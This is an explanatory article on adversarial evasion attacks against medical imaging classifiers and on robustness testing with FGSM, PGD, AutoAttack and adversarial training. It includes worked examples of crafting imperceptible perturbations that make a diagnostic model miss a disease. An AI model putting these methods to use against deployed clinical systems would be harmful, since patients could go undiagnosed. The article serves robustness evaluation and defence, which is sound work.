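# Adversarial evasion of clinical classifiers, and testing for it with PGD and AutoAttack

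## What is an adversarial input to a diagnostic model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. In medicine, the input may be a chest X-ray, a skin photograph, a tissue slide or an electrocardiogram, and the model is a classifier that suggests a diagnosis. Sending such an input to a trained model is called an evasion attack.

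A model correctly classifies an X-ray that shows a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Someone with a copy of the model then computes a faint pattern and adds it to the image. The X-ray looks the same to a person, but the model now returns "no finding" with a probability close to 100%. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) did this to a whole test set, and also turned healthy images into false alarms. Their model was right on 94.9% of the unaltered images and on none of the altered ones. Its average confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer, rose from 96.1% to 100.0%. The claim that nobody could see the changes rests on the researchers' own qualitative judgement.

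### From pixels to a decision

An image reaches the model as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In the notation of Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, the probability of class k is

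p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the logits are 2 for pneumothorax and −1 for no finding. Softmax gives 95% and 5%. If an attack moves the logits to −3 and 4, the probabilities become 0.1% and 99.9%. A very confident wrong answer needs only a wide gap between two scores.

What happens to the probabilities next depends on the type of output, and so does the meaning of a "wrong answer".

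A binary model reports one probability, for example that the lung has collapsed, and compares it with a threshold. The threshold is often 0.5, but a screening service that wants to miss few cases might set it at 0.2. An attacker must then lower the probability further to hide a disease, but can raise it less to cause a false alarm.

Other models choose one of several classes and report the one with the highest probability. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) tests a chest X-ray model of this type, with the classes COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. Because the class probabilities add up to 1, an attack that lowers the probability of one class must raise that of another.

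A multi-label model reports several findings at once, each with its own probability and threshold. The probabilities need not add up to 1, since a patient can have both fluid around the lung and a mass in it. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked models with 15 such labels. They counted an attack as successful only if every disease truly present fell below its threshold, and let the other labels vary freely. Under that rule, an attack that hides the mass but leaves the fluid counts as a failure, although it may cause a cancer to be missed. A team that counted any single flipped label as a success could report a much higher success rate for the same model.

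An attacker also needs a measure of how wrong the model is on a given image, called the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 6.9 when it is 0.1%. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number that could change. Developers train a model by computing the slopes for its internal weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes for the pixels, which show where to brighten and where to darken the image to increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that produced the pneumothorax result, repeatedly computes these slopes and changes the pixels in small steps.

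### How big is a small change?

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the definition of an adversarial example as

x̂ = x + δ, with f(x̂) ≠ y and d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ the perturbation, f the model, y the correct label and d a measure of distance. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. The formula includes no check that y is still the correct diagnosis for the altered image. Instead, ε is meant to be small enough that no change within it could alter the correct diagnosis. Whether a particular ε is small enough is a clinical question, and the answer may differ between a large pneumothorax and a faint cluster of calcium specks.

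The distance is usually a norm, which reduces the whole perturbation to one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The choice of norm can greatly affect how two perturbations compare. In a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 1/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of 0.88. Turning a single black pixel white gives 1 in both norms. The two changes are about the same size in L2, but the single-pixel change is 255 times larger in L-infinity. Most medical attack studies use L-infinity.

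An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 one level is 1/255. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this step as a reference size for perturbations, because the file format discards smaller differences and a classifier therefore has no good reason to change its answer over them. However, developers often rescale pixels before passing them to the network, and the same ε then corresponds to a different change in grey level.

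| Input, and the range that the model's scale covers | Change per pixel at ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|
| 8-bit image, scaled 0 to 1 | 1 grey level |
| 8-bit image, scaled −1 to 1 | half a grey level |
| 12-bit scan, whole range scaled 0 to 1 | 16 stored levels |
| 16-bit scan, whole range scaled 0 to 1 | 257 stored levels |
| CT scan, window of 400 Hounsfield units scaled 0 to 1 | 1.6 Hounsfield units |

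Published budgets are hard to compare for this reason. Ma and colleagues scaled their images from −1 to 1 and reported results at ε = 1/255. If they set the budget on that scale, it was half a grey level, and saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round each such change to zero or a full level. Finlayson and colleagues used ε = 0.02 without stating the pixel scale, so their budget could be five grey levels or half that. The smallest budget that Gabriel and Yusuf tried, 0.021, is 5.4 grey levels if it is 2.1% of the intensity range, as they describe it. But they also standardised their images, dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225, and if they applied the budget after that step, it was 1.2 grey levels.

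In scans with more than 8 bits, the visibility of a perturbation also depends on the display window. CT scanners commonly store 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels, and record density in Hounsfield units, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. No screen can usefully show that whole range at once, so the viewing software stretches a band of densities, the window, from black to white and cuts off everything outside it. Suppose a developer scales the full 12-bit range from 0 to 1 and allows ε = 1/255. Each pixel can then move by 16 levels, or about 16 Hounsfield units where one level is one unit. In a lung window 1,500 units wide, that is fewer than 3 of the screen's grey levels. In a brain window 80 units wide, it is about 51, a fifth of the way from black to white, and a radiologist would have a fair chance of seeing it. If the developer applies the window first and attacks the windowed image,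 ε = 1/255 is one displayed grey level. But an attacker would then need to alter the image after windowing, and may only have access to the stored scan.

An attacker's access to the model is part of the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks along similar lines in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a grey-box attacker knows some of them, and a black-box attacker knows none. An attacker without the internals can try a transfer attack, computing the change on a different model and hoping that it also works on the target. The attacker may want a particular wrong answer, chosen in advance (a targeted attack), or accept any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). These are the same for a binary model, because only one wrong answer is possible.

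### Changes that are not adversarial examples

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, whereas in data poisoning the attacker tampers with the training images so that the model learns something false. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review for radiologists, makes the same distinction. Testing a finished model against evasion attacks gives no assurance about its training data.

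A model's accuracy on noisy images is very little evidence of how well it withstands attacks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared random noise with crafted changes on pictures of handwritten digits. Noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits left accuracy at 51%, while crafted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. Random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out in the model's arithmetic, whereas an attacker chooses every change to push in the same direction.

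Chest X-rays vary with the patient's position, the detector and the image processing. Nobody picks these differences to defeat a model, though they can be far larger than any attack budget. Gabriel and Yusuf argue that clinical systems may already be at risk because calibration differences and JPEG compression produce changes of similar size to their attack. Similar size does not support this conclusion, because the effect of a change depends so much on its direction, and they did not test natural changes. Scanner differences do cause failures of their own. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) says adversarial attacks are "nowhere close" to being the biggest concern about medical machine learning, and he lists dataset shift first, where the data in use differ from the training data.

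Someone can also tamper with a scan by painting in a tumour or erasing one, as in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018). A model that reports a painted tumour is wrong about the patient but has classified the image correctly. Because tampering changes the correct reading of the image, the result is not an adversarial example, and a more robust model would not help. The distinction is not always sharp. Pal and colleagues altered X-rays with an image generator instead of a pixel budget, and in about a quarter of the multi-disease images the clinicians' reading changed as well, which makes those images closer to tampering.

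Some researchers use "adversarial" more broadly. Finlayson describes a return to defining attacks by intent, so that a doctor who picks the most favourable of several genuine images to sway an insurer's algorithm counts as an attacker. That definition is sensible for fraud. PGD and AutoAttack, the standard tests, require a narrower one because a computer can only search for the worst case within a specified set of changes.

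### Measures, and three uses of "verification"

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a given attack at a given budget. Robust sensitivity is the share of diseased cases still detected under the same conditions. The attack success rate is usually the share of originally correct predictions that the attack makes wrong, but some studies divide by all images, including those the model misclassified before the attack.

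These measures diverged widely in the small chest X-ray test by Gabriel and Yusuf, who applied a one-step attack to 150 images, 50 from each class. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to a robust accuracy of 62.0%. The attack success rate, counted over the 134 images that the model first classified correctly, was about 31%. The model detected all 50 COVID-19 cases before the attack and 36 after it, a robust sensitivity of 72%, although they do not use that term. It classified 13 of the 14 missed cases as other pneumonia and only one as healthy. It also classified 24 of the 50 healthy patients as having pneumonia. A hospital worried about missed infections would read these results differently from one worried about needless treatment. With 50 cases, sampling error alone gives the 72% a range of roughly 58% to 83%.

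For medical devices, verification means checking that a device meets its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its intended use. A specification might require a robust sensitivity of at least 90% under a named attack at ε = 1/255. Engineers can verify this by running the attack, but they need validation to determine whether a device that meets this requirement is fit to sort patients in an emergency department.

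Machine-learning researchers use "validation" and "verification" differently from regulators. Their "validation set" is a batch of images held back for tuning, such as the one Pal and colleagues used to set their thresholds. In everyday speech and in many papers, "verify" means to check. In the robustness literature, "verification" often means a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a prediction, a property also known as certified robustness. A manufacturer can verify a device in the regulatory sense without such a proof.

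### Origins

People were rewording spam to slip past filters well before deep learning. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks had a similar weakness, named adversarial examples, and found that many of them also fooled networks trained on different data. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues published the fast gradient sign method, which made attacks take little compute by using only one gradient computation per image. The first medical studies followed in 2018, from groups including those of Finlayson, Paschali and Taghanaki. Ma and colleagues report that Paschali's group reduced accuracy on medical images from above 87% to almost zero. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that Taghanaki's group tried several attacks on two chest X-ray networks. In March 2019 Finlayson and his co-authors wrote about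 the subject for doctors and policymakers in *Science*, with insurance claims as their main example. Finlayson wrote at the time that attacks on imaging systems were still hypothetical, since he could find no insurer or regulator using computer vision to approve anything.

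## How does projected gradient descent find one?

Projected gradient descent treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible within the budget:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss and ‖δ‖∞ is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation. There are too many candidates to try them all. Even if each pixel of a 224 by 224 grey image can only stay the same or change by one grey level in either direction, the number of possible images has almost 24,000 digits. Gradients make the search practical because one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel.

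### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The symbol ∇L is the gradient, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, giving +1 where brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 where darkening it does. The attacker can ignore the size of the slopes under the L-infinity norm because each pixel has its own limit, and even a pixel with a gentle slope may as well move all the way to it. Under the L2 norm the pixels share one limit, so the attacker keeps the relative sizes of the slopes and moves the steepest pixels furthest.

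A single gradient step can be enough to find an adversarial example. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), one step at ε = 0.01 made a network that assesses CT images misclassify one, with no visible change to the image.

But FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original image, and in a deep network those slopes change as the image changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested this on 50,000 photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy of a standard image classifier at a budget of 2 grey levels, then did little further damage until the budget passed 32. When they took many small steps and recomputed the slopes after each, the attack did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48.

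### Many steps: the PGD update

PGD repeats the following update:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) )

Here x(t) is the image after t steps and α is the step size, usually a fraction of ε. At each step, the attack recomputes the gradient at the current image. Although the method is called gradient descent, it increases the loss, because descending on the negative of the loss is the same as ascending on the loss.

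The symbol Π is the projection, which moves an image that has left the allowed range to the nearest point inside it. For the L-infinity norm, the projection treats each pixel separately and moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to exactly ε away. The attack must also clip each pixel to valid image values. With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel that starts at 0.98 may range from 0.88 to 1.00, and a black background pixel can only get brighter. Kurakin and colleagues combined both limits in one formula and used steps of one grey level.

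A model that takes three pixels as input is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose it computes the logit z = w·x + b, with weights w = (4, −3, 2) and b = −1.5. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), then turns the logit into a probability of disease. The patient has the disease, and the pixels are x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.60). The logit is 2.0 − 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.50, which gives a probability of 0.62.

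The loss is −ln p, and its slope for each pixel is −(1 − p) times that pixel's weight. The gradient is therefore about (−1.51, 1.13, −0.76), with signs (−, +, −). To increase the loss, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. This example uses ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and starts from the original image to keep the arithmetic readable.

| Step | Pixels | Logit | Probability of disease |
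|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.44, 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.52 | −0.22 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Each full step lowers the logit by 0.04 × (4 + 3 + 2) = 0.36. The third step would take the pixels to (0.38, 0.52, 0.48), each 0.12 from its original value, so the projection brings each back to within 0.10. Further steps end at the same point. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the model misses the disease from the second step on. With a screening threshold of 0.2, it still detects the disease after the third step, and the attacker would need a budget of about 0.21 to make it miss.

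FGSM reaches the same final image in one step of 0.1 because the slopes of this model never change sign. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the budget does more harm. Their example model told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which rose to 99% at ε = 0.25.

### Why tiny changes add up

A budget of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, which a person could easily see. A much smaller budget is enough for real images because they have so many pixels. In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, the best attack moves the logit by ε × m × n. For 50,176 pixels (224 by 224), weights of size 0.02 and ε = 1/255, that is about 3.9. This would lower a logit of 2 to −1.9, and the probability from 88% to 13%, without changing any pixel by more than one grey level.

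If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by one level, most of the effects cancel, and their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. The logit then typically moves by about 224 × 0.02/255, or 0.02. The crafted change moves the logit 224 times as far as a typical random change of the same size.

This example uses a linear model with conveniently chosen weights, so it does not predict how any particular diagnostic network will behave. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur, but note that adding up weights this way overstates the damage possible in a deep network.

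### Random starts, restarts and targets

In a deep network, the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and the starting point determines which one an attack climbs. PGD therefore usually starts at a random point within the allowed range. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes this random start as essentially the only difference between PGD and Kurakin and colleagues' earlier basic iterative method. The attack library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) likewise implements the basic iterative method as PGD without random initialisation.

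Restarts repeat the whole attack from new random points, and the tester counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows why this matters with a model that has three classes and a single input number. Raising the number brings one wrong class closer to the correct one, but never past it within the budget. Lowering the number lets the other wrong class win. Half of all random starts lead the attack to raise the number and fail, so a single run succeeds 50% of the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time.

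Gowal and colleagues avoid the dead end by attacking towards each wrong class in turn. This uses the targeted form of PGD, which lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class, so the plus sign becomes a minus:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) − α · sign(∇L_target(x(t))) )

The choice of target class matters clinically when some errors are worse than others. Gabriel and Yusuf's untargeted attack rarely made an infected patient appear healthy, and a targeted attack towards "normal" would have tested that danger more directly. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both targeted and untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack is easier in theory because any error counts, but targeting each class separately sometimes finds errors that the untargeted attack misses.

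### Adversarial training

PGD became a standard test largely through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who used it to train networks as well as to attack them. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made afresh during training. They wrote its aim as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

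where θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, applied to the attacked images. For each batch, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting images. With seven PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

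Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary MNIST network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% after FGSM. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 45.8% accuracy under attack but reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. Small networks trained this way sometimes gave every image the same label. Networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets learned to handle FGSM but were not robust to PGD.

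A small worst-case loss in the formula would guarantee that no allowed change can fool the model. Training does not provide that guarantee, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Taking the weight gradient at a single worst-case image is another approximation, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem they cited to justify it does not strictly apply to their networks. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a later result by Latorre and colleagues, who showed that updating the weights with this gradient can increase the worst-case loss.

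Maximising the loss also doesn't always produce a misclassification, even when one is within reach. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that developers use cross-entropy because classification error jumps between right and wrong, which gives gradient methods no slope to follow. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that this substitution voids the guarantee of robustness. Suppose an attack on a three-class model can reach two images. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 40% and the others 30% each. In the second, the correct class has 45% and one wrong class 50%. An attack that maximises the loss prefers the first image because its loss is higher (0.92 against 0.80), although the model classifies that image correctly and misclassifies the second. This cannot happen in a two-class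 model with a threshold of 0.5.

### Is PGD the strongest attack of its kind?

Mądry and colleagues also studied how reliably PGD finds the inner maximum. For five images from each dataset, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran each attack until the loss levelled off. The attacks ended at many different images, about as far apart as random points within the budget. Yet for each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers.

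"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss is unlikely to find a much better maximum than PGD does. On this view, PGD is a universal "first-order" attack, and a model that resists it should resist all other attacks that use the slope of the loss but not its curvature.

This is a conjecture with some experimental support, and Mądry and colleagues say that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. If the starting points that lead to such a maximum make up one millionth of the allowed range, 100,000 random starts have about a 10% chance of hitting one. The images tested were also small. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, while a 224 by 224 X-ray has 50,176. The losses of a diagnostic network on full-size scans may not group in the same way.

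Later attacks on the two networks that Mądry's group released as a public challenge lowered their accuracy under attack only a little. Gowal and colleagues reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21% with a better-tuned PGD, and the CIFAR-10 network's to 44.03% with their attack that targets one class at a time. These results are roughly what the conjecture predicts for these models, but we can't assume the same for a model whose gradients are misleading.

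### Settings that a PGD result depends on

The same network can get quite different scores from attacks that all have the same budget. These are the results of Mądry and colleagues for their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
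| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Any accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better search could only find more errors. Restarts helped here even though the final losses were close together, probably because a slightly higher loss can flip the prediction for an image near the decision boundary. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found something similar on CIFAR-10. Raising the number of steps to 100 only lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%, but an outside evaluator who added 1,000 restarts measured 52.9%. He used 1,000 test images, so sampling error of about 3 points either way could explain part of the drop.

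Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more errors. If it does, the first run was too short. They see little reason to limit an attacker to 100 steps, since few realistic attackers could run 100 but not 1,000. They also mention earlier work in which at least 10 random starting points were effective.

The step size has to suit the budget and the number of steps. A pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range may need to travel 2ε to reach the other. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2 grey levels with a budget of 8, so a pixel could move at most 14 of the 16 levels in its range. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tuned the step size separately for each ε, because smaller budgets typically need smaller steps. Gowal and colleagues found that the common recipe of fixed steps of about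 ε/10 with cross-entropy loss was never the best choice on the models they tested.

A reader needs seven settings to interpret a PGD result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, states all of them for a test on small grey images of clothing:

| Setting | Durgule's test | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L-infinity | Shows whether ε limits each pixel or the whole perturbation |
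| ε | 0.1 and 0.2 | Sets the largest change allowed |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1, with no further normalisation | Converts ε to grey levels, here about 25 and 51 |
| Step size | ε/4 | Shows, with the number of steps, how far a pixel can travel |
| Steps | 20 | Shows whether the attack had time to finish |
| Restarts | 3, keeping the worst result for each image | Shows how widely the attack searched |
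| Loss | Cross-entropy | Shows what the attack was maximising |

Leaving out the pixel scale can make the larger of two perturbation budgets look smaller. Mądry and colleagues give budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, but the 0.3 is on a scale from 0 to 1 and equals about 76 on the 0-to-255 scale used for the 8. For a model that reports several findings at once, the description of the loss should also say which findings the attack tried to change.

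A test report should name the software too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) summarises a benchmark that scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best known result. Changing the software library cut one attack's score on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 26%.

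## What does AutoAttack add, and does it fit clinical models?

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that run without tuning. An image counts as broken if any one of them succeeds. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), after many published defences had turned out weaker than their developers reported. The tester chooses the norm and ε. The software sets the step size, loss, number of steps and restarts, the settings that make PGD results hard to compare.

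### Where ordinary PGD falls short

PGD usually keeps one step size throughout, however many iterations it has and even after the loss stops rising. Croce and Hein tried seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on four adversarially trained networks and ran each attack for 1,000 iterations. The loss tended to level off below the value their own method reached. This weakens the common check of doubling the number of steps, because an attack with an unsuitable step size may find nothing more after doubling, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had run long enough.

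Cross-entropy can also fail as a loss. Its slope is −(1 − p_y) with respect to the logit of the correct class y, and p_i with respect to the logit of each wrong class i. Both shrink towards zero as the model becomes more confident. Take a two-class model with logits of 2 for pneumothorax and −1 for no finding, on an X-ray that does show a pneumothorax. Multiplying all of the model's logits by a positive constant never changes which is higher, so every decision stays the same, but the slopes change enormously:

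| Logits | Gap | 1 − p_y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 3 | 0.047 |
| 20 and −10 | 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 200 and −100 | 300 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |

PGD under the L-infinity norm uses only the sign of each slope, so a tiny slope works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero. Networks commonly run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. In the last row, every slope rounds to zero, so PGD changes no pixels. The model looks perfectly robust, but its decisions are just as fragile as in the first row.

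Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry in its gradient was zero, and an attack on cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. PGD became much more effective when they divided the logits by a constant. An attack with a different loss reduced accuracy to 41.16% without rescaling.

### Auto-PGD chooses its own step size

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, each large enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range. Each update combines 75% of the newly computed move with 25% of the previous one, which stops the attack from changing direction too abruptly.

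At set checkpoints, APGD halves its step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the previous checkpoint left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the attack continues from the best image it has found.

In a run of 100 iterations, APGD's checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval allows a wide search, and the shorter later ones refine the result. With a budget of 8 grey levels, the step size starts at 16 levels. If APGD halves it at every checkpoint, it ends at a sixteenth of a level.

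Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of iterations and restarts. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that most often did best. Changing the loss made a bigger difference, lowering APGD's average to 48.53%.

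### The DLR loss ignores the scale of the logits

That better loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, max z_i is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the prediction is correct and positive when it is wrong.

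Suppose the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula contains only differences. The loss therefore cannot saturate just because the model is confident.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which tries to raise the logit of one chosen wrong class, z_t, above that of the correct class:

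Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator now includes the fourth-highest logit, z_π4, because otherwise the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target was the third-highest class. AutoAttack runs this attack against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

The simpler Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It avoids the softmax and needs only two classes, but it still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle weaken an attack that uses it. Croce and Hein found that CW performed about as well as DLR on average, though on some models it left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did.

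### FAB and Square Attack search in other ways

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit, ε. At each step it approximates the boundary between two classes as flat, moves towards it, and pulls the image back towards the original. AutoAttack counts the attack as successful if the change it finds is within ε. It uses a targeted version of FAB because the untargeted version needs gradients for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with hundreds of classes.

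Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can find errors in a model even when the model's gradients are misleading (gradient masking). It changes a square region at a random position, checks the model's output scores, and keeps the change if it helps the attack. The squares get smaller during the search. Andriushchenko et al. report in *Square Attack* that this search sometimes outperforms attacks with full access to the model.

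| Attack | What it searches for | Standard effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Highest cross-entropy within ε | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD-T | Highest targeted DLR within ε | 9 targets, 100 iterations each |
| FAB-T | Smallest change that reaches a target class | 9 targets, 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | An error within ε, using scores only | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

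### Taking the worst result for each image

AutoAttack combines the results of its four attacks image by image. If two attacks each break 30 out of 100 images, and 10 of those images are broken by both, robust accuracy is 50%. Reporting either attack alone would give 70%. To save time, the software passes only the unbroken images to the next attack. Images that the model misclassified before any attack count as errors from the start.

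Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published models with deterministic outputs, most of them built to resist attacks. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 percentage points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

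The four attacks performed very differently on CIFAR-10 networks by Mądry's group, Wang and Zhang, Xiao's group and Pang's group. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Developers of the network | No attack | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group, 2018 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 |
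| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 92.80 | 58.6 | 29.35 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 |
| Xiao's group, 2020 | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 |
| Pang's group, 2020 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 |

On the network by Pang's group, APGD-CE alone gave a robust accuracy of 89.48%, but APGD with a different loss broke every test image at the same budget. FAB failed completely on the network by Xiao's group, where Square Attack did best. On the network by Wang and Zhang, APGD-T and FAB-T broke partly different images, so the combined robust accuracy is lower than with either attack alone.

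The attacks gave nearly the same result on the network from Mądry's group. AutoAttack's 44.04% is also almost the same as the 44.03% that Gowal and colleagues obtained by targeting each class in turn. An automatic test can match a careful manual one when the model's gradients are useful.

Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, produced these results themselves, but the models they tested came from 35 papers by many groups. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. They tuned nothing for individual models, so the gains are unlikely to come from fitting the attacks to particular networks. However, all the models classified handwritten digits or ordinary photographs, and each chose among at least ten classes.

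### Are all four attacks necessary?

In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues removed parts of AutoAttack to measure what each contributed. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks, including one whose defence relies on misleading gradients. On one of the ordinary robust networks, APGD-CE broke 28.6% of the images. Adding APGD-T raised this to 32.2%, but FAB-T and Square Attack added nothing. Running all four attacks took 33 times as long as running APGD-CE alone.

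The results were similar on the other two ordinary networks, where FAB-T and Square Attack changed the success rate by at most 0.1 points. On the network with misleading gradients, the two APGD attacks succeeded on 75.6% of the images, and Square Attack raised the total to 86.5%.

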